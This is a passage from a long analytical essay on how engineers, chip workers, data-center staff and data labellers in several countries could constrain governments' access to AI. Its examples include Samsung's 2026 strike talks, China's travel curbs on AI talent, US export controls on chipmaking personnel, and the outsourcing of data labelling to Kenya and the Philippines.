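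Russia may lose more in the long term from the emigration of its engineers. In 2024 the Dutch parent company of Yandex, Russia's leading search engine, sold its Russian business and became Nebius. It kept more than a thousand staff, many of them engineers who had left Russia, and now builds AI data centers and rents computing power to Microsoft and Meta. Emigration weakened Russia's ability to build new technology, but Moscow's police have continued to use face recognition to find protesters and men avoiding the draft.

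Russia has also frightened the scientists who stayed. After the security service arrested three specialists in hypersonic flight from one Novosibirsk institute, their colleagues wrote in a 2023 open letter that they did not see how to go on working when any article might lead to a treason charge. Aviation Week's *Russian Security Forces Target Hypersonic Scientists* reports that Stalin's police arrested the entire directorate of the country's main aviation institute in October 1937. Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia’s century of scientific autarky* also compares today's treason trials to Stalin's efforts to silence scientists. The threat of a treason charge can keep scientists quiet, but those who avoid publishing or meeting foreigners will also learn less from colleagues abroad.

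### Keeping engineers in China

China has tried harder than Russia to attract scientists. The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered scientists who returned from abroad research money and bonuses of up to a million yuan. A 2023 study in *Science* found that young scientists who came back under the plan later published more as team leaders than similar scientists who stayed overseas, mainly because they had larger teams and more funding. The same year, Reuters reported that a successor programme offered 3 to 5 million yuan.

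The government has also recently made it harder to leave the country. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials decide whom to restrict based on each person's importance to the country, not just seniority. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by September the requirement had spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives the number of people affected.

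From 15 September, new rules also let the Chinese authorities bar citizens from leaving the country for legal violations that threaten national or industrial security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export violations* (2026).

The government seems mainly to fear losing technology to the United States, but the restrictions would also make it harder for an AI researcher to quit and go abroad rather than work for the state. A researcher who cannot leave might still work less hard or refuse at home, but that would be riskier if their family needed official approval to travel. The restrictions may also backfire, because ambitious engineers could go abroad before they become important enough for anyone to stop them.

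Most Chinese engineers who build surveillance systems probably don't need to be threatened into doing it. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that their suppliers then produced more new software for both government and commercial customers. An engineer at such a company can work on software that both unlocks phones and helps the police find protesters.

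Chinese programmers sometimes protest. In 2019 they organised a large online campaign against working 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. No comparable campaign against surveillance has become public, but anyone who started one could go to prison, and censors would probably delete it.

Quiet refusals are even harder to find. In 2021 a former employee of ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, told the news site Protocol that their team had been asked for software to detect Uyghur speech in live videos so that the company could cut off the streams. The team decided not to build it, on the grounds that they had too little Uyghur speech to train it on and that moderators already watched the most popular streams. Those may have been the real reasons, but an engineer who objected to the project might have given a manager the same ones.

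## Strikes and unions at chipmakers and data centers

Chip workers in South Korea can refuse much more openly than programmers in China. In May 2026 unions at Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, were days away from an 18-day strike, and the prime minister went on air to ask both sides to settle.

AI needs a lot of memory, because a processor can't work faster than it receives data. Nvidia's AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, and only SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it in large quantities. Memory was already scarce in 2026, so SK hynix and Micron could hardly have made up for a long stoppage at Samsung.

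### Why stopping a fab is expensive

A fab makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Machines add a layer of material, print a pattern on it, etch away the unwanted parts and clean the wafer, then repeat this for the next layer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, wrote in 2021 that the whole process can take up to 1,400 steps and about 12 weeks, or as many as 20 weeks for the most advanced chips. A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month therefore has roughly 300,000 unfinished wafers at any time.

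Many of these wafers can't sit long between steps, because their surfaces react with air or collect particles. The machines also need steady power, gases and temperatures. After an interruption, engineers have to test and readjust the machines. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas led the local utility to cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin. Production took about six weeks to return to nearly normal. Samsung put the damage at about 71,000 wafers and 300 to 400 billion won, or roughly $300 million.

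A strike need not do that much harm. If a union gives notice, managers can hold back new wafers and move those already in production to a stage where they can safely wait. The effect on customers is also delayed, because a wafer takes three or four months to become finished chips.

### Samsung's strike in 2024

Samsung kept unions out for most of its history, and its leader, Jay Y. Lee, did not promise to end that policy until 2020. In July 2024 the National Samsung Electronics Union, which had about 30,000 members, called the company's first long strike. The union counted about 6,500 strikers at the start, roughly 5 per cent of Samsung's staff in South Korea. Samsung reported no disruption to production. The strikers were losing wages, and fewer took part as the weeks went by. They returned to work in early August without an agreement.

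Two years later, far more people were willing to join. Samsung was making record profits from AI, and its workers knew that SK hynix had agreed in 2025 to share 10 per cent of its operating profit with its staff. Samsung capped bonuses at half of a worker's annual salary. Its unions wanted it to abolish the cap, pay out 15 per cent of operating profit and put the new terms into employment contracts, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court orders Samsung union strike to not impact chip volume*. Samsung offered 10 per cent and a one-off payment.

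### One night in April

Turki (2026), in *Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits*, reported that about 40,000 workers rallied on 23 April at Samsung's complex in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Many of them skipped the night shift afterwards. The union claimed that output that night fell by 58 per cent in Samsung's foundry business, which makes chips designed by other companies, and by 18 per cent in its memory chip business. Samsung declined to comment, according to Jin (2026), in *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*.

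The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* gives figures from industry sources for individual production lines.

| Part of Samsung's chip business | Fall in output during the night shift |
|---|---|
| Foundry, overall | 58.1% |
| Foundry, most affected line | 74.3% |
| Foundry, least affected line listed | 42.7% |
| Memory, overall | 18.4% |
| Memory, most affected line | 33.1% |
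| Memory, least affected line listed | 3.2% |

Memory fabs make a few standard products in huge numbers, so machines can do most of the work. A foundry may make hundreds of different designs at once and needs skilled people at more steps. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung chip workers vote to accept $340,000 average bonus* later gave 58 per cent as the fall in overall fab output, but that figure covers only the foundry. The fall in memory production, which matters more for AI, was less than a third as large.

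One eight-hour shift can't show what would happen in a long strike. Wafers might spoil and faults accumulate, or managers might find ways to run the lines with fewer people. Yonhap (2026) reported that analysts disagreed about this, with some expecting little effect because memory fabs are highly automated.

### The court and the prime minister

The unions planned to strike from 21 May to 7 June. 송, a reporter for the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, estimated that more than 30,000 people would join, while Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) put the number at more than 45,000. Union leaders expected about 50,000, according to The Korea Herald's *Court mandates normal operations for critical chip production facilities during strike*. Samsung's chip division had about 78,000 employees, so these estimates would equal 38 to 64 per cent of its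 staff if nearly all the strikers worked there.

On 17 May Prime Minister Kim Min-seok said a shutdown of Samsung's chip factory could cost up to 1 trillion won a day, or nearly $700 million. He was trying to prevent the strike, so he had a reason to choose a high figure. The April night shift also suggests that many lines would have kept running. But customers could have added to the losses. Samsung executives reportedly told the union that some buyers might stop accepting chips made during a strike because they couldn't be sure of the quality.

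The next day a court in Suwon granted much of the injunction Samsung had requested. South Korean law requires strikers to keep doing work that prevents damage to equipment and materials. The judges accepted Samsung's argument that this included loading new wafers and managing their movement through the fab. The unions had to let this work continue at its usual staffing and capacity, so about 7,000 employees would have to stay on duty. The court also barred the unions from occupying buildings or blocking the entrances.

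The wafers' fragility made a strike powerful, but it was also the court's reason for limiting one. In effect, the judges set a minimum crew and barred its members from striking. It isn't clear how much Samsung could have produced with that crew. The Straits Times reported that the strike was not supposed to reduce production volume, but according to 송, Samsung still expected disruption.

Each of the two main unions would have had to pay 100 million won for every day it broke the order, and each of their leaders 10 million. Split among 45,000 strikers, all these fines would have come to about 5,000 won each per day, or a little over $3. The personal fines were more serious, since a leader could have owed 180 million won after 18 days. The largest union promised to obey the order and still go ahead with the strike.

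The government also had a stronger measure, emergency arbitration, which the labour minister can order if he decides that a dispute is likely to harm the economy or daily life. The order immediately bans industrial action for 30 days, longer than the planned strike, while the National Labor Relations Commission mediates. The commission can then impose a settlement. Governments had used this power only four times, most recently against Korean Air's pilots in 2005.

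President Lee Jae Myung is a former rights lawyer whom many people regarded as friendly to unions, but on the day of the ruling he wrote that management's rights deserved as much respect as labour's.

The strike at Samsung Electronics never happened, so nobody knows how well the injunction would have worked. There is some evidence from its sister company Samsung Biologics, which makes medicines for other firms. A five-day strike there in May cost about 150 billion won in sales, according to a brokerage estimate cited in *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes* (Kim, 2026). A court had already barred strikes in three production processes. On 16 October, shortly before the union was due to begin a three-week strike, an appeals court extended the ban to all nine processes that the managers had listed.

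The union called a smaller strike instead. UA.News' *Samsung Biologics union to vote on joining FKTU* reports that about 500 people in jobs such as quality control and logistics stopped work from 6 November, and that Samsung Biologics said production had continued without disruption. The company had reason to play down the strike, but the workers who could most disrupt production could no longer lawfully take part.

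### The bonus deal

Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon took over the Samsung Electronics talks himself, and the two sides reached an agreement about 90 minutes before the strike was due to begin. Samsung agreed to put 10.5 per cent of its chip division's operating profit into special bonuses, paid in shares. Workers can sell a third of the shares at once, another third after a year and the rest after two. They also get an average pay rise of 6.2 per cent and a regular cash bonus.

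The special bonuses depend on the division making more than 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035. Jin and Kim (2026) reported that some memory workers could expect around $416,000 for 2026, and that 74 per cent of the 62,616 voters approved the deal.

These terms make another strike costlier for the workers. If an 18-day strike had reduced the chip division's profit by 1 trillion won a day, the bonus pool would have shrunk by about 1.9 trillion won, or roughly 24 million won ($16,000) per employee. That is much less than the hundreds of millions of won that a memory worker could expect.

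Losing the whole bonus would hurt far more. Samsung will pay the first one only to employees who are on the payroll and not under suspension at the end of 2026, according to ANI's *Samsung’s semiconductor division employees to receive special bonus in spring 2027*. A worker whom Samsung suspended that December for refusing an order might lose more than several years' salary.

The deal also divided the staff. Employees who make phones, televisions and home appliances could expect shares worth only about 6 million won. In a smaller union made up mostly of these employees, 21 per cent of voters approved the deal. Even some chip workers were angry that colleagues in memory would get so much more. Tom's Hardware reported slowdowns in the foundry and in the division that tests and packages chips, where people were cancelling meetings and putting off decisions. Packaging is essential for high-bandwidth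 memory, so a few resentful people there might delay AI chips without a strike.

A union of non-chip workers had left the joint negotiations on 4 May, and its members could not vote on the deal. It asked the Suwon court to suspend the agreement, but the court refused in June. *법원, 삼성전자 DX노조 '임금협약 효력정지' 가처분 기각*, a report by the Yonhap news agency (연합뉴스), explains that the deal would have passed with about 59 per cent even if all of the union's roughly 12,000 members had voted against it. In August the union took its case to a regional labour commission, arguing that the negotiators had failed in their duty to represent everyone fairly. 강 (2026), in *삼성 DX노조, 끝난 임금협상 뒤집을 카드 꺼냈다*, notes that a finding of discrimination could reopen the talks.

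The largest union had more than 76,000 members during the negotiations, a majority of Samsung's employees. It had lost that majority by 5 June, according to *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026), and by the end of the month it had 55,200 members. The remaining members still backed its leader, Choi Seung-ho, who won a confidence vote with 87.5 per cent, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung union chief survives confidence vote after wage backlash*.

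In September the union's members voted to admit only chip workers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung Electronics' union now only open to semiconductor workers* (2026). This may make the union more united in its next dispute over chip bonuses, but it will have fewer allies elsewhere in the company. Employees there applied to set up a sixth and a seventh union in November, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026) and 류's *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진* (2026).

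The deal encouraged unions in other South Korean industries to demand a share of profits, and some also wanted protection against losing jobs to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026). On 3 September the labour ministry issued guidelines under which employers need not bargain over bonuses fixed as a share of profit. A union demanding such bonuses can't ask the labour commission to mediate, so it can't gain the right to strike that way, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Firms need not bargain over profit-linked bonuses, Labor Ministry says*.

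Samsung's workers could still strike for a fixed sum or a higher salary. But within four months of the settlement, new government guidelines had made it much harder to strike lawfully for what the union had originally demanded. The guidelines also excluded decisions to build new plants, including Samsung's plans for the country's southwest, from compulsory bargaining, according to The Korea Times' *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining* (2026).

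### SK hynix and TSMC

SK hynix reached its 2026 agreement without a strike. Its managers wanted to pay 60 per cent of the profit-sharing bonuses in shares, although they had promised cash a year earlier. The two production workers' unions rejected this, then accepted half cash and half shares, with 57 per cent in favour. *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 of the unions' 16,000 members voted. Unions that can get so many members to vote could probably organise a strike quickly, even if their members currently have little reason to want one.

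Workers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced processors, have no union to call a strike. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, openly opposed unions. The company's board also approved about NT$140 billion ($4.3 billion) in staff bonuses and profit-sharing for 2024.

Taiwanese law lets as few as 30 employees form a company union. But a union can strike only after mediation has failed and a majority of all its members have approved the strike in a secret ballot, so TSMC's workers could hardly organise a lawful strike within days. They might manage it within a few years, since Samsung faced a rally of 40,000 people six years after it promised to accept unions.

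### Who builds data centers

In the United States, unions are much stronger among the people who build data centers than among those who run them. Local 26 of the electricians' union, which covers the Washington area, says its members build 97 per cent of the data centers there (Hsu, *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, 2026). In Columbus, Ohio, data centers account for 60 per cent of another local branch's work, an apprentice told Labor Notes (*On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise*, 2026).

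National figures are harder to interpret. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union estimates that it has members on more than 90 per cent of data-center projects, but a contractors' trade association thinks that only about a third of the people who build data centers are in unions, as in other commercial construction (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). Both figures could be right, because one union crew may work alongside many non-union ones.

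These workers are scarce, and a project can't open without electricity and cooling, so a strike could delay new data centers. But their unions want more construction. They have lobbied for data centers at council meetings and opposed a moratorium proposed in Maine. Hsu interviewed an apprentice who was saving for a house. He earned $43 an hour, and more for overtime, and had just gone up to 60 hours a week.

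Mark McManus, the president of the plumbers' union, responded to critics who think unions have become too close to technology companies by saying that if his union refused the work on principle, "the data centers would still be getting built". He may be right, since two-thirds of the workforce may be outside unions, though non-union contractors would need time to find enough skilled people. Construction unions have won concessions on chip factories. In 2023, Arizona unions opposed TSMC's plan to bring in about 500 workers from Taiwan, and that December they reached an agreement with the company on training and hiring.

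### Who runs them

Once a data center is open, few people can interrupt its operation, and many of them work for a contractor or a landlord. In February 2026, technicians at a site run by Prime Data Centers near Chicago petitioned for a union election. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) case record, *Prime Data Centers, LLC* (2026), shows a vote of nine to none in favour. In August, the operating staff of an EdgeCore site in Santa Clara, California, voted eight to six against a union, according to the NLRB's *Mount Elbert EdgeCore Services, LLC* (2026).

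Ten people may be easier to organise than 10,000, and if those ten have the only keys and the necessary training, they could have a lot of workplace power. But both companies lease space to other businesses, so a tenant may be able to move its computing elsewhere during a strike. The technicians may also have no say over what runs on the machines they keep cool.

Winning a union election doesn't give workers a contract. According to SMART, a union of sheet-metal and transport workers, a first contract takes an average of 465 days after certification, when the two sides reach one at all. At that rate, the Chicago technicians would get theirs in July 2027. SMART says workers at SPX, which makes cooling equipment, struck more than once and got a contract in under six months. It attributes the speed to their importance to the data-center business, though this is the union's account of its own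 success.

Pay is the usual complaint among operating staff as well. Operators at a data center in Pueblo, Colorado, that serves the state lottery worked 12-hour shifts around the clock. They began organising when they found that new colleagues earned much more than they did, and they won their union election, according to CODE-CWA's *Data Center Operators of Colorado-CWA Union Celebrates NLRB Election Victory*.

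Contractors can also make organising risky. In 2021 the staffing company Modis suspended Shannon Wait, who repaired servers at a Google data center in South Carolina, after she had complained about conditions and supported a union of Google workers. The union filed charges with the labour board on her behalf. She got her job back, and the case led to a public notice that workers could discuss their pay. No strike by operating staff at a large AI data center seems to have made the news, so nobody has tested how long such a center would keep running without them.

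On 2 September 2026, about 14,000 security officers at the Californian offices of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google authorised a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The officers work for security firms such as Allied Universal and Securitas. A strike might leave offices unguarded, but it wouldn't stop a model from running in a distant data center.

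Since 1947, American law has barred the labour board from certifying a union for guards if it also admits other workers, partly because Congress feared that guards would side with strikers. The Chicago and Santa Clara bargaining units both exclude guards. If technicians refused to run a ruler's AI, guards in a different union would therefore decide who could enter the building.

### Strikes over pay and strikes against a government

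Samsung's workers frightened the government so much that a minister settled their dispute, but they were asking for bonuses. A memory worker who expects $400,000 from a strike has a strong reason to join one. A strike over the government's use of AI would offer no comparable payout, and the phone and appliance workers who felt cheated in May might not support it.

South Koreans sometimes strike against a president. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, his decree banned strikes. The next day the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions called for a general strike until he resigned, and Hyundai Motor's workers stopped work for two hours per shift on 5 and 6 December. But parliament had already voted to end martial law within about three hours of his announcement, while many of the soldiers sent to stop the vote held back. Samsung's fabs kept running, and even if they had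 stopped, martial law ended far too soon for a chip shortage to matter.

In a longer crisis, a strike at Samsung would probably hurt a South Korean ruler financially before it affected his AI. The company accounts for nearly a quarter of the country's exports, and running data centers already have the memory chips they need. The Shah of Iran likewise lost oil revenue before his army ran short of fuel.

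A ruler would have good reason to act as quickly as South Korea's elected government did, and might go beyond fines and mediation. He could arrest the organisers or have soldiers escort the 7,000 essential workers to their jobs. But to keep a fab productive, engineers have to make careful adjustments as well as show up, and soldiers would struggle to judge whether they were making them properly.

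## Workers abroad and the governments they can constrain

The United States and China both depend on engineers in other countries for AI chips. Neither government can easily arrest those engineers, so they could refuse to help it at less risk than its own citizens could. An American or Chinese ruler also couldn't send soldiers into Samsung's fabs in South Korea, as a South Korean ruler could. So far, though, foreign specialists have withdrawn from a country's chip industry mainly because another government ordered them to.

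### From a German mirror to a data center

The most advanced chips depend on mirrors that Carl Zeiss makes in southern Germany. ASML builds the mirrors into extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines in the Netherlands, and TSMC uses these machines to make Nvidia's processors in Taiwan. TSMC also packages most of the processors with memory, much of it from South Korea. Other companies build the packaged processors into servers, many of which go to American data centers.

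ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale in 2019 under heavy American pressure. Chinese companies bought older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, and more than 300 now seem to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Engineers can use them to make AI chips for Huawei by exposing each wafer several times, although this costs more and spoils more chips.

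The table gives rough estimates of how soon someone buying AI chips would notice a stoppage at each stage.

| Stage | Whose workers could stop it | Government they answer to | How soon the buyer would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | Zeiss | Germany | after a year or more |
| New lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | after one to three years |
| Repairs to those machines | ASML's service engineers | the country where the fab is | after a few months, or longer with spare parts |
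| Processors | TSMC | Taiwan | after three to six months |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | mainly South Korea and the United States | after three to six months |
| Running the data center | technicians on site | the country where it stands | after hours or weeks |

Workers early in this chain would find it hard to aim a strike at one ruler. TSMC has many customers, and its staff may not know who will end up with a particular wafer. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when American rules barred it from continuing without a licence. Four years later the research company TechInsights found a TSMC processor inside a Huawei AI chip. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered the processor. If TSMC's managers could miss this, an engineer tending one machine had little chance of noticing.

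The United States can forbid many foreign sales of this kind because nearly all advanced fabs use some American technology. It has no similar legal power to make a Dutch or Taiwanese company supply it. But it can threaten tariffs, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Taiwan's government would therefore have strong reasons to end a workers' strike aimed at the US government.

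### Why a ruler can wait

Cutting off a government's supply of chips limits what it can add long before it limits what it already does. Suppose a government has 100,000 working AI chips and plans to buy 100,000 more each year. If 9 per cent of its working chips fail every year, the rate estimated earlier from Meta's records, it would have about 350,000 working chips after three years. If its suppliers stopped today, it would have about 75,000. That is a quarter less computing power than it has now, but nearly four-fifths less than it had planned to have.

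75,000 chips could be enough for a ruler who uses AI to read his citizens' messages, but one who needs to keep up with another country's AI might find the shortage serious within a year, particularly if that country is also getting better chips.

American export controls work with the same delay. In 2026 the Commerce Department tried to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. Its new guidance covers future purchases, and data centers that already have the chips can keep operating, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*.

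Chipmaking machines, unlike the chips they make, need constant adjustment and new parts, so the people who service them can affect a fab much sooner than the people who build new machines. American engineers serviced these machines in China until October 2022.

### Americans in Chinese fabs

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. It also barred "US persons" without a licence from helping Chinese factories develop or produce advanced chips. According to Fortune (2022), this was the first time American export controls on China had applied to people as well as organisations. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains that "US persons" covers American citizens and green-card holders wherever they work, and anyone in the United States.

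Nobody seems to have published a total of how many people left. Nikkei Asia estimated that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals, according to Fortune. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies, according to Jeong's *What about US export controls... "At least 43 Americans hold executive positions"*.

The best-documented withdrawal was at Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of flash memory, which stores data. Dozens of people from American equipment companies worked at its factory, according to Asia Economy's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*. Within a week of the announcement, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were pulling their workers out. The companies also stopped supporting the machines YMTC already had and suspended installation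 of new ones.

YMTC also asked its own American staff in core technical jobs to leave, though TelecomLead could not establish how many there were (*China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*). Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American employees to stop developing components and machinery. ASML barred its American staff from serving Chinese customers, but its other engineers could still do so.

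At first, companies withdrew more people than the rule required. Three weeks later, officials clarified that the rule covered people who delivered restricted equipment, authorised its delivery or maintained it. Clerical staff were exempt, and many chip designers were probably unaffected, according to Daily Maverick's *US ban on Americans aiding China chip firms narrower than feared* (2022).

The engineers had to withdraw. Anyone who deliberately broke the rule risked up to 20 years in prison, and their employers could lose access to American technology. Many voluntary refusals fail because workers can't be sure others will join them, but engineers at Lam knew that the same law applied to those at KLA. Engineers who wanted to leave Chinese fabs over surveillance, for example, would have had to persuade one another first, and many might have lost their jobs.

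A few people chose China. The Chinese equipment maker AMEC listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as an American citizen in its 2022 annual report and as Chinese in its 2024 report, according to Caixin Global's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026). But two other AMEC executives resigned to comply with the American rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*.

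### How China adapted

At the time, Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that YMTC would eventually have to reduce or stop production if it could not repair its machines or install new ones. YMTC reportedly cut about a tenth of its staff in early 2023 but kept operating. One source had told Bloomberg that the company could probably run some production lines on stockpiled components, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory*.

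By 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly supplied more than half the equipment in YMTC's third fab in Wuhan. YMTC wants to raise that share to 70 per cent but still needs foreign machines for its most advanced memory, according to Li (2026) in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

Other Chinese fabs have made a similar change. Chinese companies made about 35 per cent of the equipment installed in the country's fabs in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. But 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, notes that their share was only about 23 per cent by sales value.

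The averages also hide large differences between machines. Chinese companies supply more than 80 per cent of the machines China uses to strip light-sensitive coatings off wafers, but less than 5 per cent of its lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. A new etching or deposition machine takes 18 to 24 months to qualify for an advanced production line, so a fab that loses its foreign supplier can't replace it quickly even if a Chinese machine exists. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) reports that China's share of the worldwide lithography market was 0.2 per cent in 2025.

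It is hard to say how much the loss of American engineers slowed China, because the United States restricted equipment on the same day. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* shows that China's effort to replace foreign machines began long before the rule.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA still earned about $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. They are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still do. So China has never had to run those fabs without the foreign companies whose help is hardest to replace.

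### What if ASML left too?

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill introduced in April 2026, would try to end this help. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions, including a ban on servicing machines already in China. If they refused, the United States would try to impose the ban itself. The Dutch government formally rejected the proposal in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

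Some experts think the machines would all stop working within a year, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, though ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would shut down. IO+ expects fabs to produce fewer good chips after 12 to 18 months. Most of the engineers who service these machines are Chinese people whom ASML and Tokyo Electron hired locally. If the companies left, fabs could hire the same engineers directly, probably at higher pay.

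Spare parts might be a bigger problem. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and ASML usually gets them from its subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply substitutes, but nobody has shown that it could keep hundreds of machines running.

In 2026 China also adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. As a result, ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law.

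Chinese manufacturers plan to build five DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). Even if all 25 worked well, they would equal only about 8 per cent of the ASML machines now running in China.

China has relied on former ASML employees for EUV. Reuters found that a team of them had built a prototype in Shenzhen by early 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025). The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The team has struggled most with copying Zeiss's optics, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside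 China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*.

A company can refuse to supply a country, but former employees can still take its knowledge there. A voluntary boycott by ASML's engineers would need to last for years, and it would have the same weakness, because a few dozen experienced people who disagreed with it could be very useful to the boycotted country.

### Data workers in Kenya and the Philippines

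People who label data and moderate content are much easier to replace than lithography engineers. Reis leaves out these labelers and moderators when discussing AI workers as geopolitical actors, although models depend on their work.

Nobody knows how many people do this work. In 2023 The Washington Post cited informal government estimates that more than two million Filipinos did online piecework of this kind. At least 10,000 of them worked on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. Of the 36 workers the newspaper interviewed, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments they had earned.

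Time reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Their employer, Sama, charged OpenAI $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama ended the contract eight months early, after a dispute over illegal images. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later, so losing this supplier evidently did not stop the company.

Kenyan workers have had some success in court. Daniel Motaung, a content moderator who had tried to organise colleagues at Sama, sued the company and its client, Meta, in 2022. When Sama gave up content moderation the next year, about 260 moderators were due to lose their jobs, and more than 180 people joined a second lawsuit. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that both cases against Meta could go ahead in Kenya.

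More than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi in May 2023 to form an African Content Moderators Union. But Meta had already given Sama's moderation work to another contractor, Majorel, and the Guardian reported in 2025 that much of it had since moved to Ghana. In March 2024 the data-labelling platform Remotasks closed to workers in Kenya with hardly any warning. A labelling company may need only a few weeks to recruit people with laptops in another country, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

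The Kenyan government has also tended to side with the clients. President William Ruto has backed a change in the law to protect outsourcing companies from lawsuits like these, because he wants the jobs.

Many data workers can't refuse to help a government because they don't know they are helping one. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had used online pieceworkers to label images for Project Maven, the Pentagon drone contract that Google's own engineers protested against. The labellers did not know what the images were for. If they had known, they could have mislabelled some, but companies often give the same image to several people and discard answers that don't match. Secret mislabelling would therefore work only if most of the people who saw each image took part.

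Laboratories increasingly pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write harder training examples. These experts are scarcer and might have more bargaining power, though only over the next model.

### Making chips at home

A government can reduce its dependence on foreign workers by building its own fabs, but it usually needs those workers to get started. TSMC planned to begin production at its first Arizona fab in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people skilled enough to install the equipment. It said it would send technicians from Taiwan. A year later, The New York Times reported that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

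If those employees had gone home that summer, the fab would probably have opened much later. But their departure would matter less to the United States each year as they trained Americans, so foreign workers who help build a domestic fab gradually lose the power to block it by leaving.

A government can also drive such workers away by accident. In September 2025 American immigration officers arrested more than 300 South Koreans helping build a battery factory in Georgia for Hyundai and LG. Most flew home within days, and Hyundai's chief executive expected the factory to open at least two or three months late.

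Moving one stage of chip production to the United States does not move the others. The Arizona fab was making Nvidia's Blackwell processors by October 2025, but they had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American company Amkor plans to start packaging chips nearby in 2028. Even then, ASML's machines and most of the memory will come from abroad.

Domestic production also changes who could refuse. An American ruler can't arrest engineers in Taiwan, but he can arrest those in Phoenix and deport any who are on visas. American engineers, though, vote in US elections and may care more about what their government does. The ruler would probably still prefer engineers in the US, because he could at least try to coerce them.

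### Which governments are most exposed

Governments that rent AI are the easiest to cut off. In July 2025 Microsoft stopped providing email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court. A small government that ran its police files through an American company's model could lose access just as suddenly.

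Employees of an American AI company might also have more influence over a small foreign government that buys from the company than over Washington. Google risked a fight with its own government if it refused the Pentagon, but it would lose little by dropping a small foreign customer. That customer could, however, look for another supplier or run a freely available model on a few hundred chips of its own.

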